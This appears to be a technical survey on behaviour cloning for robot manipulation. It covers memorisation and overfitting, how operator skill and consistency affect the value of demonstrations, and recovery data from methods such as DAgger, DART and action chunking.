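Park and Levine found two cases where policies trained on fewer demonstrations did better. On a task with one block, policies trained on 10,000 demonstrations beat those trained on 50,000, and on the drawer-and-window task, 10,000 beat 30,000. The differences were small but statistically significant over four independently drawn datasets of each size. If overfitting did harm, the larger datasets should have produced better policies, because they are harder to memorise.

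Codevilla and colleagues reported a similar reversal in driving, and other researchers saw one in robotics. Both groups suspected that their larger datasets differed in composition from the smaller ones. That cannot explain the reversal in OCBench, where the small and large datasets come from the same script.

Such reversals are probably uncommon. Kripner and Straka saw none between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations. In their runs, a smaller dataset did as well as a larger one until the network had completed one pass through the smaller dataset, and did worse after that. In Cowling's experiment, ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 rollouts with 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 with 100. Neither study used datasets as large as those where Park and Levine found the reversal, so it may appear only when demonstrations are already plentiful.

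Park and Levine consider three explanations for their overfitting results. One is that a flow policy's loss is the wrong measure. Held-out action error followed success more closely than the loss did, which fits the findings on real robots. But success kept rising after 200,000 steps, by which point action error had levelled off, and action error did not explain the reversal either.

Another possible cause is that the network was too small for the larger dataset. Park and Levine repeated the comparison with networks four times as large (540 million parameters), and training on the smaller dataset still gave better results. They trained only two of these networks per setting, but the result makes limited capacity unlikely to be the only cause.

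Finally, they suggest that memorising protects the policy from compounding error. A policy that closely follows the nearest recorded movement stays near situations in the demonstrations, even if that movement is not ideal for the exact position of the blocks. Blending many recordings may instead let it drift into situations that no demonstration contains. This could also explain the reversal, since a larger dataset offers more neighbouring recordings to blend or switch between, though nobody has tested that step.

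The evidence for this idea is indirect. In a later experiment, Park and Levine trained policies on the same information but rescaled some of the inputs, for example by multiplying the position coordinates by 10. The policies had almost the same training and held-out errors but very different success rates. On one task, they then used the script to generate a new plan from each situation that the policies reached when run. The gap between the policy's action and the script's plan correlated with success more closely than held-out error did.

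Success therefore seems to depend on what a policy does in the situations its own actions lead to, and rescaling the inputs may change which recorded situations it treats as close. But this experiment used a constant supply of new demonstrations, so the policies had little chance to memorise any. It supports the premise of the nearest-recording explanation but does not test whether policies succeed because they memorise demonstrations.

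### Policies that act like lookup tables

In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested directly for memorisation. They used 30 demonstrations to train a diffusion policy to grasp a cup. The cup was in a different position on the table in each demonstration, but never in a square in the middle. They then placed the cup between the training positions, moved it slowly through that square and added distracting objects. In some tests they replaced one camera's view with a picture of a cat or a dog.

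To tell replay from interpolation, they defined a similarity score:

S = 1 − d₁/d₁₂

Here d₁ is the average distance between the policy's movement and the closest recorded movement, and d₁₂ is the distance between that recording and the second closest. An exact replay scores 1. If the two recordings are 4 centimetres apart and the policy moves halfway between them, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

When the cup stood midway between two training positions, the policy almost exactly replayed a recording from one of those positions. A policy that had learned how grasping varies with the cup's position should score near 0.5 there. The policy still produced a recorded movement when shown the cat or the dog, and with strong distractors it often produced the same one or two movements.

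He and colleagues then built an actual lookup table. A small network turns the current camera images into a short code, finds the most similar code in the training data and replays the movement stored with it. On the training positions it grasped the cup every time, as the diffusion policy did, using about 0.3% of that policy's computing time. A table that compared raw images pixel by pixel succeeded in only 63% of runs, so a policy has to learn which images are alike even if it copies the movements. A policy that replays recordings can also correct itself to some extent, because it takes new camera images after each short sequence and can pick a different recording.

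This result comes from one task with very few demonstrations, and He and colleagues do not claim that it holds for larger datasets. In a toy example, they trained a network with about 9.5 million parameters to generate points on the outline of a star. With 20 example points it reproduced those points, but with 100,000 it learned the outline. Robot policies trained on thousands of hours of data may have moved some way towards the second case.

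### When the memorised actions are wrong

A policy that replays recordings performs about as well as the recordings do. Suppose the operator drops the cup in one recording out of five, and each recording is the closest match for an equal share of the cup positions on the table. A policy that faithfully replays the closest recording will drop the cup in about a fifth of its runs, even where neighbouring recordings show a good grasp.

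The results in favour of long training are weak evidence about this case, because the actions that the policies memorised were mostly good. Park and Levine by default trained only on successful demonstrations, and so did Kripner and Straka, whose scripted demonstrator succeeded 93% of the time even before failures were removed. Cowling's operator had one consistent habit that did not suit the robot, pausing before moving, and the diffusion policy copied the pause so well that the robot hardly ever started. It is unknown whether a shorter training run would have prevented this.

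A direct test would add a known amount of noise to the recorded actions and measure success at intervals during training. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) does part of this. On simulated running tasks, it disturbs the demonstrator's movements by set amounts and compares recording the disturbed action with recording the intended one. However, the disturbances are meant to widen coverage. No published cloning study appears to have varied label noise while tracking success during training.

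The closest controlled evidence comes from image classification. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 showed cars with a random "cat" or "dog" label. In small or shallow networks, accuracy on new images of cats and dogs eventually fell as the network memorised the cars, as the textbook account predicts. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had fitted every random label, and lost little or nothing afterwards. The results were the same when the random labels were on pictures of cats and dogs, which is closer to the case of an operator who sometimes makes mistakes.

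Their mathematical analysis of a simpler model suggests how this is possible. The model has one component that learns a rule shared by all examples and another that can store individual exceptions, and the ratio of their strengths determines whether early stopping helps. If the storing component is too weak, the model has to distort the shared rule to fit the random labels, and accuracy falls late in training. If it is strong enough, the model can store the exceptions while leaving the rule largely unchanged, and accuracy improves until the model fits every label. At the boundary between the two cases, fitting every label gives the lowest error that any version of the model reaches at any point in training. The analysis does not explain how large networks come to behave similarly.

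This may not carry over well to cloning. A memorised exception is harmless only if it doesn't affect what the model does on other examples. In He and colleagues' small dataset, each recording determined the movement for all the cup positions around it, so a bad recording would have led to bad movements at all of those positions. With more data and several recordings for every situation, a policy might keep the exceptions isolated, as the large image networks did. Even then, a single wrong action could lead to further errors that compound, which doesn't happen when classifying images.

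### Students that learn their teacher's mistakes

Early stopping has helped in another setting where the training labels are flawed. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a small language model label examples of a task and then trained a much larger one on those labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two the larger model made up:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

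The ceiling is the larger model's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. A student that imitated its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen all the training data once, so it cannot have been memorising examples by repetition. It was learning to predict the teacher's errors, which carry over to new examples because they follow a pattern. On a set of language tasks, stopping at the best moment recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, but finding that moment required correct labels, which would not be available in practice. Choosing when to stop by agreement with the teacher's held-out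 labels recovered 10 points less of the gap than stopping at the best moment.

The kind of error made a large difference. Burns and colleagues created several sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Students trained on randomly flipped labels often kept improving throughout training, while those trained on the small model's real errors improved and then declined. The decline came much sooner when the errors followed an easy rule, such as flipping the labels of the longest examples. This matches the difference between random and systematic error in demonstrations, and suggests that long training is riskier when demonstrators share a habit than when they make unrelated mistakes.

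Later work mostly supports the warning, but not as a universal rule. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) advises against excessive training on a weak teacher's labels, based on both theory and experiments. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that, in a simple setting with plenty of data, the student at some point in training fits every correctly labelled example and none of the mislabelled ones. With a finite dataset, though, the student can surpass its teacher without stopping at that point. The research group EleutherAI repeated the basic experiment with openly available models, using held-out labels from the teacher to decide when to stop training. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement, but none of the remedies the group added consistently improved results further.

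Removing doubtful labels is an alternative to stopping early. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had the teacher model answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers mostly agreed. On a set of school-level problems, this raised one student model's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.3%. Stricter filtering eventually lowered performance because it removed hard questions along with wrong answers.

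One weakness in the comparison with robots is that a large language model can already get right much of what its teacher gets wrong, and early stopping preserves that ability. A policy trained on a task from scratch has no better behaviour to preserve. Even pretraining may not supply much of that behaviour. In a partial test with 10,000 demonstrations, Kripner and Straka found that a policy without π0.5's robot pretraining did as well as one with it.

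The difficulty of choosing when to stop training does carry over. Held-out demonstrations from the same operators contain the same habits, so a policy that copies a shared mistake more closely will have lower loss and action error on them. Rollouts at several points in training can expose the mistake if someone checks whether the policy completed the task.

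## How much a poor demonstration is worth

Teams that collect robot data often have recordings from both experienced operators and beginners. They need to know whether the beginners' recordings help and, if so, how many are as useful as one good recording. For the best-studied group of operators, the number ranges from about 1.1 to 1.9, depending on the task and how long the robot is allowed to take.

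### Operators of uneven skill

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, had six people remotely control simulated robot arms, each recording 50 demonstrations per task. The researchers labelled two operators Better (experienced), two Okay (adequate) and two Worse (inexperienced), and released the recordings in a collection called robomimic. In the Can task, the arm moves a drink can from a large bin to a smaller one. In the Square task, it picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod, which takes more precision.

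The researchers trained two kinds of cloned policy on each group's data. One uses only the current observation, and the other is a recurrent network that also keeps a memory of recent observations. The table gives the success rate of the best checkpoint, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Can, no memory | Can, recurrent | Square, no memory | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
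| 100 Worse | 57% | 92% | 22% | 39% |
| 100 Okay | 72% | 95% | 27% | 45% |
| 100 Better | 83% | 99% | 59% | 66% |
| 100 Better and 100 Worse | 76% | 100% | 47% | 73% |

Policies with and without memory both performed better when trained on demonstrations from more skilled operators. But adding 100 Worse demonstrations to 100 Better ones on the Square task helped the recurrent policy and harmed the one without memory, so the value of a demonstration depends on the policy being trained. Mandlekar and colleagues point out that people's earlier actions, as well as their current observations, influence what they do next. Memory may also help a policy use its recent movements to distinguish whether it is following a fast or slow operator, though the study did not test this.

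A policy can succeed more often when trained on consistent data than on a larger mixed set. On Square, the recurrent policy succeeded in 84% of rollouts after training on 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator, and in 78% after training on all 300 from the six operators.

Failed demonstrations seem to do more harm than clumsy ones. In a separate test on Can, one operator recorded a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. In the failures, the operator tossed the can outside the bin. The recurrent policy trained on all 200 recordings succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the policy trained on 100 Better demonstrations. This comparison is rough because the two datasets may differ in other ways.

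### The data multiple

Guo and colleagues measure the gap between groups as a data multiple, k, because a difference in success rates does not show how many more demonstrations would close it. This multiple is the number of demonstrations a training set needs to reach a given success rate, divided by the number an all-Better set needs to reach the same rate. A multiple of 1.55 means that policies trained on 62 Worse demonstrations succeed as often as policies trained on 40 Better ones, so each Worse demonstration is worth 1/1.55 = 0.65 of a Better one.

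To measure how much a poor demonstration is worth, the researchers trained recurrent policies on between 12 and 100 Square demonstrations from the two Better operators, the two Worse operators, or all four. They repeated this 24 times with different random choices of demonstrations. They ran each policy from the same 100 starting positions for up to 200 seconds and recorded when it first succeeded, which let them calculate success rates for any shorter time limit without retraining.

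They plotted success against the number of demonstrations N, using ln N on the horizontal axis and the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), on the vertical axis. On these scales the results for each group lie close to a straight line, and the researchers gave all the lines the same slope β. The multiple comes from the horizontal distance between two lines:

ln k = (z_B − z_W) / β

Here z_B and z_W are the average log-odds for the all-Better and all-Worse sets. In one repetition, the all-Worse line lay 0.73 to the right of the all-Better line, so k was e^0.73 ≈ 2.07. A Worse demonstration was therefore worth 0.48 of a Better one. The published multiples are averages over all repetitions.

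Sets containing Worse demonstrations gained somewhat less from extra data, so the lines are not exactly parallel. If the multiple followed this difference, it would grow by about 31% between 12 and 100 demonstrations. A single multiple is therefore an average over the sizes tested and may understate the gap for larger sets.

### Slow operators produce slow policies

On Square, the all-Worse multiple fell from 1.55 at robomimic's usual limit of 25 seconds to 1.30 at 40 seconds and 1.11 at 100 seconds. On Can, it fell only from 1.88 at 25 seconds to 1.61 at 100 seconds. Measured by ln k, raising the limit to 100 seconds removed 75% of the gap on Square and 24% on Can.

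The Square gap shrank because many policies trained on Worse data completed the task late. With 100 demonstrations, their success rate rose from 35% within 25 seconds to 52% within 100 seconds, while the rate for policies trained on Better data rose only from 55% to 57%. Of the 100 Worse demonstrations on Square, 13 also run past 25 seconds.

The policies copied the operators' pace. Among rollouts that succeeded with a single grasp, the all-Worse policies took 1.95 times as long as the all-Better ones to get from the grasp to the goal, while the Worse operators took 1.74 times as long as the Better ones. Other rollouts finished late because the robot lost its grip or had to grasp the nut again. Pauses explain little of the difference in length between the Worse and Better recordings. Removing nearly motionless steps reduced the ratio of their average lengths only from 1.93 to 1.81.

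A diffusion policy showed the same pattern on Square. With 100 demonstrations and a 25-second limit, it succeeded in 62% of rollouts when trained on Worse demonstrations and 75% when trained on Better ones. With a 100-second limit, the rates were 75% and 76%. On Can, most of the gap came from rollouts that still failed after 100 seconds, and Guo and colleagues do not identify the cause.

Slowness also carries over on a real robot. In *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team (2026) trained π0.5 to move blocks with two arms. Each training set had 100 demonstrations, and up to 80% of them contained pauses and detours. At 80%, the average path in the recordings was 21.5 centimetres longer than in the clean set, and the policy reproduced about 90% of that increase, with a path 19.4 centimetres longer. It reproduced only 45% of the extra jerk,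 the rate at which acceleration changes. The policy took 32.6 seconds from first movement to final release, instead of 25.3. Smoothing the recordings would therefore have removed only part of the problem. The experiment covers one task and one type of policy.

Slowness is easier to correct than a bad grasp because the recorded movements are usable. Playing every recording at double speed can fail, since some phases need care. Cao, Niu and colleagues (*AdaTempo*, 2026) observe that operators differ in overall speed but tend to slow down at the same phases of a task. Their method lines up the recordings by phase, ranks each recording's phases by speed and takes each phase's median rank across recordings. It then speeds up the recordings most in phases where operators consistently move fast, such as carrying an object through free space, and less during grasps and insertions. Policies trained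 on the altered recordings completed tasks up to 3.57 times as fast as the original demonstrations.

### Mixing operators has its own cost

If each demonstration kept its value when a team pooled the groups, the multiple for a mixed set would follow from the all-Worse multiple. For a set in which a share s of the demonstrations is Worse:

1 / k_mixed = (1 − s) + s / k_Worse

For a half-and-half set on Square at 25 seconds, this gives 0.5 + 0.5/1.55 = 0.82, so the predicted multiple is 1.22. The measured multiple was 1.37. To match 100 Better demonstrations, a mixed set needed about 137 demonstrations, 13% more than the predicted 122. Guo and colleagues call this difference the excess.

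The excess stayed between 13% and 14% at every time limit from 20 to 200 seconds, whereas the gap between the groups shrank as the limit increased. On Can, the excess was 9%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 17%.

One possible cause was that the policies were trained on too much Worse data. Robomimic's standard procedure gives longer recordings more weight, and the Worse half of a mixed set supplied 66% of the training sequences. To check this, the researchers trained another 576 policies, half with the standard procedure and half with every demonstration sampled equally often. The excess was 15% with the standard procedure and 14% with equal sampling, so unequal sampling does not explain it.

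Mixing better and worse demonstrations can cancel the benefit of better operators. With 100 demonstrations and a 100-second limit, policies trained on the mixed set succeeded in 47% of rollouts, compared with 52% for those trained only on Worse data. But adding Worse demonstrations to an existing Better set raised success at every size tested, from 12 of each to 40 of each.

These results are compatible because they answer different questions. The first compares two sets of equal size, and the second compares a set with one twice as large. Dividing the size of each Square set by its multiple shows how many Better demonstrations it is worth:

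| Training set | Worth at 25 seconds | Worth at 100 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 Better | 40 | 40 |
| 40 Better and 40 Worse, if values simply added up | 66 | 76 |
| 40 Better and 40 Worse, as measured | 58 | 67 |
| 80 Worse | 52 | 72 |

At 100 seconds, a demonstration in an all-Worse set is worth about 0.9 of one in an all-Better set. Replacing half of an all-Worse set with Better demonstrations therefore helps little, and the harm from mixing the two kinds outweighs that benefit. Adding 40 Worse demonstrations to 40 Better ones does the same harm but doubles the data. The order of the last two rows at 100 seconds is less certain than the benefit of adding data. At 24 demonstrations, the mixed and all-Worse sets did equally well.

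### Whether beginners are worth paying

Worse demonstrations also take longer to record, so a team that pays by the hour pays more for each one. If recording time is the only cost, hiring the Worse operators saves money when their hourly pay, as a fraction of the Better operators' pay, is below

1 / (r × m)

where r is the ratio of recording times and m is the number of Worse demonstrations that do the work of one Better demonstration. For a new Square dataset at the 25-second limit, r is 1.93 and m is 1.55, so the Worse operators would have to earn less than a third of the Better operators' pay.

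The threshold is stricter for a team that already has 40 Better demonstrations. Adding 40 Worse ones is then worth only as much as adding 18.4 Better ones, so m is about 2.2 and the break-even pay is 24%. With a 100-second limit, the thresholds rise to 47% for a new dataset and 35% for an addition. Even with this longer limit, the slower all-Worse policies achieved 26% fewer successes per unit of running time.

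These figures apply to beginners at one stage of training, and people improve. In the Maniformer team's collection logs, six operators increased their output to between 2 and 4.5 times its initial level over five to seven weeks.

The multiples come from four operators and two simulated tasks, in which the policies received exact object positions instead of camera images. The published intervals cover variation between training runs but not between operators, so four other operators could produce quite different numbers. The skill labels are also only a rough guide. When Guo and colleagues trained policies on 40 demonstrations from one operator at a time, the two Worse operators' data had multiples of 1.41 and 2.53 relative to the average Better operator's. One Okay operator's data had a multiple of 1.58, so it ranked below the first Worse operator's.

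### Skilled operators who conflict

Low skill explains only part of the harm from mixing operators, because pooling the two Better operators' demonstrations also hurt performance. At 40 demonstrations, it took about 1.4 times as many of their pooled recordings to match those of an average Better operator alone. By this estimate, pooling two experienced people did about as much harm as relying on the more useful of the two beginners. Pairs of one Better and one Worse operator performed roughly as expected from their individual values and this same pooling effect, though the intervals are wide.

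*Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning* (Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2022) shows how two successful demonstrations can conflict. To reach a nut on a table, one person moves across and then down, while another moves down and then across. Neither is likely to notice having made a choice.

On the Square task, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations from one proficient operator succeeded 38.7% of the time. Adding 50 more from the same person raised this to 54.3%. Adding 50 from another operator in the Better group instead raised it only to 40.3%, and adding 50 from one of the Okay operators lowered it to 27.3%. On a harder task, placing a hammer in a drawer, adding five demonstrations from a new operator to the original 25 cut the success rate from 25% to 4%.

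The main experiments used networks without memory, trained on squared error. Such networks tend to average conflicting actions, which probably explains why Okay data did harm here, while even Worse data helped the recurrent policies in Guo and colleagues' experiments. But memory did not reliably prevent the harm. When Gandhi and colleagues repeated the hammer task with a recurrent network, the same five demonstrations cut success from 43% to 9%.

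To detect such conflicts, they compare each new action with the prediction of a base policy made of five networks. Where the five disagree, the situation is unfamiliar, and any action counts as fully compatible. Where they agree, the score for an action is

1 − min(e²/λ, 1)

where e is the difference between the new action and the prediction, and λ sets how large a squared difference is tolerable. The score treats new situations as useful coverage and penalises only a different response to a familiar one. It can serve as a filter, but the researchers also used it to guide people while they were recording.

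In a test on a real robot arm, a policy trained on 15 demonstrations of tipping a fried egg from a pan onto a plate succeeded 60% of the time. Four new users then recorded five demonstrations each in their own way, and adding one user's recordings to the training data lowered success to 30% on average. Some had tilted the pan sideways, while the original operator always tilted it forward, and in one failed rollout the robot moved both sideways and forward. When the same users recorded five more with feedback on compatibility, success averaged 85%. All four did the guided session second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

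The method assumes that the first operator does the task the right way. If that operator has a bad habit, compatible recordings will reinforce it, and a high score does not measure whether the habit is sound.

### Differences in speed and differences in path

If the policy uses action chunking, demonstrations from two operators can also conflict even when they follow exactly the same path. Suppose each chunk lasts one second. In that time, a fast operator carries a slice of bread all the way to a plate, and a slow one carries it a third of the way. Both recordings start with the same image, but the policy must predict a different chunk for each.

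In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) remove this conflict by training a second network to predict the usual speed of movement from the camera images. For each training example, they lengthen or shorten the stretch of recording until the distance moved matches that speed, then resample it to the standard number of steps. The path stays the same, and the policy can still slow down where most operators do.

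Evening out the speeds of demonstrations in both pretraining and fine-tuning raised the average score of GO-1, a large pretrained robot policy, from 0.46 to 0.53 on four real tasks. Each attempt was scored from 0 to 1 by how much of the task it completed. The gain was about the same as from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. On two of the tasks, a version pretrained on the full original dataset did better when fine-tuned on 60 adjusted demonstrations than on 120 unadjusted ones. The adjustment would not suit tasks such as table tennis, in which speed is part of the skill.

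Guo and colleagues consider their excess consistent with this explanation, but their data are inconclusive. Policies trained separately on the two Better operators had median completion times of 7.6 and 11.2 seconds, so those operators may have worked at conflicting speeds. The times for the two Worse operators were almost equal, at 18.5 and 18.8 seconds, and pooling them appeared to do less harm. But a Better and a Worse operator differ more in speed than the two Better ones do, and pooling them was not reliably more harmful. Resampling the mixed recordings to a common speed would test the explanation more directly.

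Shi and colleagues argue that differences in path, unlike differences in speed, reflect legitimate strategies that training should keep. Their experiment evens out only speed, so it does not test the claim about paths. In *Geometric Entropy*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) varied the paths and found that the best amount of variety depends on the task and the policy.

Their measure describes how much the shapes of the paths differ. It uses only the parts of a recording in which the arm moves freely towards a target, and represents each path by 50 points spaced evenly along its length, which removes speed. It then shifts, rotates and scales the paths so that the target's position and the distance travelled no longer matter. A standard calculation splits the remaining variation into independent directions, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on. Geometric entropy is

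H = ln D + ln Σ λⱼ

where D is the effective number of directions. D is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and 4 if it is spread equally over four. The measure therefore increases both when operators use more kinds of path and when the paths lie further apart.

Luo and colleagues used a motion-planning program to generate demonstrations in simulation, so skill did not vary. They made each path pass through a point on a circle above the target, and enlarged the circle to make the paths more varied. As variety increased, the success of diffusion policies often rose at first and then fell. They suggest that nearly identical paths don't prepare a policy for small deviations, and that very different ones make it unclear which path the policy should follow.

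The best level of variety was lower with more demonstrations, presumably because these already covered more starting positions. It was also lower on an easier task. When the researchers fine-tuned π0.5, a pretrained model, more varied paths lowered success over almost the whole range they tested.

Three people recorded demonstrations on a real robot arm, 100 at each of five levels of variety, and the results were similar. As variety increased, success at stacking cubes rose and then fell, while success at opening a drawer and at putting a toy in a basket only fell. Luo and colleagues propose training first on demonstrations with similar paths. If the policy then succeeds often, adding more varied paths is likely to harm it. Otherwise, a moderate amount of variety may help. Their experiments did not include soft objects, tools or long assembly tasks, where the best amount of variety could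 differ.

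## How imperfect demonstrations can teach recovery

Flawless demonstrations record what to do on the right path but not how to return to it, because the operator never leaves it.

Suppose a robot has to follow a straight line. Let y be its distance from the line in centimetres, and let the action be a sideways movement. When the robot is off the line, the operator steers it halfway back at each step, so the right action is −0.5y. In a flawless demonstration, y and the action are always zero, so any rule that multiplies y by a constant fits the data perfectly.

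The rules lead to very different behaviour once the policy controls the robot. The table shows what happens if a slight bias pushes the robot 0.1 centimetres off course at every step.

| Rule the network happens to learn | Error on the demonstrations | Distance from the line after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5y (steer back, as the operator would) | 0 | 0.2 cm |
| 0 (ignore the distance) | 0 | 2 cm |
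| +0.2y (steer further away) | 0 | 18.7 cm |

A few recordings of the operator bringing the robot back to the line would be enough to choose between these rules, but additional flawless recordings would not help.

### Consistent actions and varied situations

Belkhale and colleagues analyse data quality through two properties. Action divergence is the difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's in the same situation. Transition diversity is how much the next situation varies when someone takes the same action in the same situation, perhaps because an object slips or a motor is imprecise. They prove that

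D ≤ (1/T) × Σ (T − t) × dₜ

Here D measures how far the situations the policy visits differ from those the demonstrator visits. T is the number of steps, t runs from 0 to T − 1, and dₜ is the average action divergence at step t. In a task of 100 steps, a disagreement at the first step counts 100 times as much as one at the last, because it affects every later step.

The bound counts disagreements in the situations that the policy itself reaches. Good data should therefore include those situations, and the actions recorded in each should be consistent enough for a network to learn. These aims can conflict because the easiest way for an operator to reach more situations is to act differently each time, which makes the actions less consistent. With a fixed number of recorded steps, covering more situations also leaves fewer examples of each, so random errors average out less. For example, 100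 steps spread evenly over five situations give 20 examples of each, but spread over 50 situations they give only two.

Belkhale and colleagues therefore recommend that variety come from the environment while the demonstrator responds consistently. Both variety and consistency are difficult to measure in human data. On robomimic's Square task, actions in similar states varied about as much in the Worse operators' recordings as in the Better operators', and the Worse recordings covered more varied states. Yet a simple cloned policy succeeded 2% of the time when trained on the Worse data and 36% when trained on the Better data. The researchers noticed that the Worse operators grasped different parts of the nut, a conflict that may not show up when single actions are compared.

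### A wrong label and a disturbed movement

Two accidents can put the line-following robot 1 centimetre off course. In one, a bump in the floor pushes the robot while the operator is steering straight ahead. The computer records an action of 0 on the line, followed by a correction of −0.5 at y = 1. Both labels are right, and the second teaches the policy to return to the line.

In the other accident, the operator's hand twitches and steers 1 centimetre sideways. The computer now records an action of +1 on the line, followed by the same correction at y = 1. The correction is as useful as before, but the +1 label teaches the policy to leave the line. If three other recordings have the right action of 0 there, a policy trained on squared error will learn the average of all four, +0.25. Many twitches in random directions would nearly cancel out, so this kind of noise does the most harm when data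 are scarce.

Belkhale and colleagues compared the two kinds of noise on the Square task, using a scripted controller as the demonstrator. They disturbed either the robot's movement or the controller's recorded action, at strengths that produced similar coverage of states. With 50 demonstrations, policies trained on disturbed movements succeeded in 69.7% of rollouts, compared with 49.3% for those trained on noisy actions. With 200 demonstrations, the gap narrowed to 82.0% against 73.0%, as expected if more data helps the policy average out noise in the actions.

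At half those noise levels, the order reversed, and noisy actions gave higher success rates than disturbed movements. The rates were 59.0% versus 39.7% with 50 demonstrations, and 78.0% versus 69.0% with 200. Each figure averages only three datasets, but mild label noise clearly doesn't always outweigh the benefit of the extra coverage.

Disturbing the movement too much can also lower success. With 50 demonstrations, raising the disturbance during recording from 0.05 to 0.2 increased success from 40% to 70% in rollouts that were only slightly disturbed. Raising it again to 0.4 reduced success to 30%, probably because the recordings were then spread too thinly. On a simpler task, steering a point around an obstacle, disturbing the movement compensated for noisy actions, raising success with ten demonstrations from 78.0% to 99.7%.

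### Collecting corrections

The DAgger algorithm of Ross and colleagues obtains correct labels in the situations where the policy needs them:

1. Record some demonstrations and train a first policy on them.
2. Run the policy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

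After the last round, the researchers keep the policy that performs best in validation. The demonstrator can share control in the early rounds so that a poor policy does not lead to long stretches in irrelevant situations, but giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best. On the line-following task, a policy that does not take its distance from the line into account would drift to y = 2. The demonstrator would label that situation −1, and the next policy would be trained on an example of how to return.

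DAgger's guarantee is useful only if the demonstrator could repair the policy's mistakes within a few steps. If one mistake ruins the rest of the run, as when the robot breaks a glass, the guarantee is no better than the one for plain cloning.

Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) argue in *DART* that collecting labels for DAgger can be tedious for people, and that the method requires repeated retraining and may take a robot into dangerous situations. On a simulated humanoid, the policies that DAgger ran to collect data earned over 80% less reward than the demonstrator. Belkhale and colleagues add that switching control back and forth between a person and the robot can make the person's actions noisier, so the extra coverage may come with less consistent actions.

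DART leaves the demonstrator in control and adds random noise to the commands that the robot executes. The demonstrator has to correct the resulting deviations, and the training labels are the demonstrator's intended actions, without the noise. To make the deviations resemble those of the final policy, DART first trains a policy on some initial recordings. It then compares that policy's actions â with the demonstrator's actions a in the same situations and calculates

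Σ = average of (â − a)(â − a)ᵀ

This matrix describes the size and direction of the policy's errors. If the policy errs mostly sideways, the noise will also push mostly sideways. DART then scales the noise to match the total error expected of the final policy, collects more demonstrations with this noise and retrains the policy on all the data. It can repeat the cycle to refine the noise.

Laskey and colleagues tested DART on a robot that had to push food packages aside in a cupboard to reach a mustard bottle. Four people each recorded 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more under each method. Policies trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded 49% of the time, while those trained with DART succeeded 79% of the time. Doubling the noise setting reduced DART's success to 72%, possibly because people found it harder to control the robot. The method's theory assumes that noise does not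 affect the demonstrator's decisions, which may not be true of people.

On four simulated walking and running tasks, DART performed about as well as DAgger. It also avoided most of the bad situations, since the added noise reduced the demonstrator's reward by only 5% on the humanoid.

Simpler noise may be enough. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* studies a single round of recording with noise that is equally strong in every direction. If the system is smooth and the demonstrator reliably recovers from small disturbances, training on an equal mix of ordinary and disturbed recordings prevents errors from growing exponentially with the horizon. The noise affects the robot through its actions, as the policy's errors do, so it pushes the robot furthest in the directions where small errors grow fastest. The recordings therefore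 contain the most corrective examples for those directions.

Ordinary recordings are still necessary because noise can shift the average path as well as spread the recordings around it. A policy trained only on disturbed recordings may keep an error that more data cannot remove. In simulation, the ratio of ordinary to disturbed recordings mattered little once there were enough disturbed ones. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, training on one round of disturbed recordings worked as well as DAgger and DART, but only when the labels were the intended actions. Training on the noisy actions ruined the policy's performance.

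Laskey and colleagues, by contrast, found that equal noise in every direction performed poorly. They fixed its variance at 1 for every component of the action, so the noise may have been too strong. The newer experiments also mixed in ordinary recordings, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

### Action chunking as a remedy

Action chunking can reduce compounding error without new recordings. Suppose the robot's own controller removes a fifth of any deviation at each step, but the policy reacts wrongly to deviations and adds two-fifths. If the policy reacts at every step, the deviation grows by 20% each time and is 38 times as large after 20 steps. If the policy instead plans five actions at a time, and the wrong reaction affects only the first, the controller has four more steps to reduce the deviation. The deviation then roughly halves over each chunk and falls to 6% of its original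 size after 20 steps.

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* proves a general version of this argument. The proof assumes that the system settles down by itself, as many robot arms do because a low-level controller steers them towards each commanded position. It also assumes that the policy's planned actions would be stable in the system they were planned for. Under these assumptions, if the chunks are long enough, the total error stays within a fixed multiple of the prediction error on demonstrations, however long the task.

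On robomimic's Tool Hang task, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased success. Predicting a long chunk but executing only its first action helped much less. Chunking made performance much worse on HalfCheetah, which needs constant correction to stay stable. Disturbed demonstrations work better for such systems.

Lazzati and colleagues question whether the policy has to execute a chunk of actions without a new observation. They tested a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from several steps earlier. On 90 LIBERO tasks, the step-by-step policy succeeded 68.9% of the time, the chunked policy 89.2% and the delayed policy 94.0%. They attribute this to older observations usually containing less accumulated error and so looking more like the training data. For smooth, predictable systems, they prove the same worst-case bound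 on compounding error for delayed and chunked policies.

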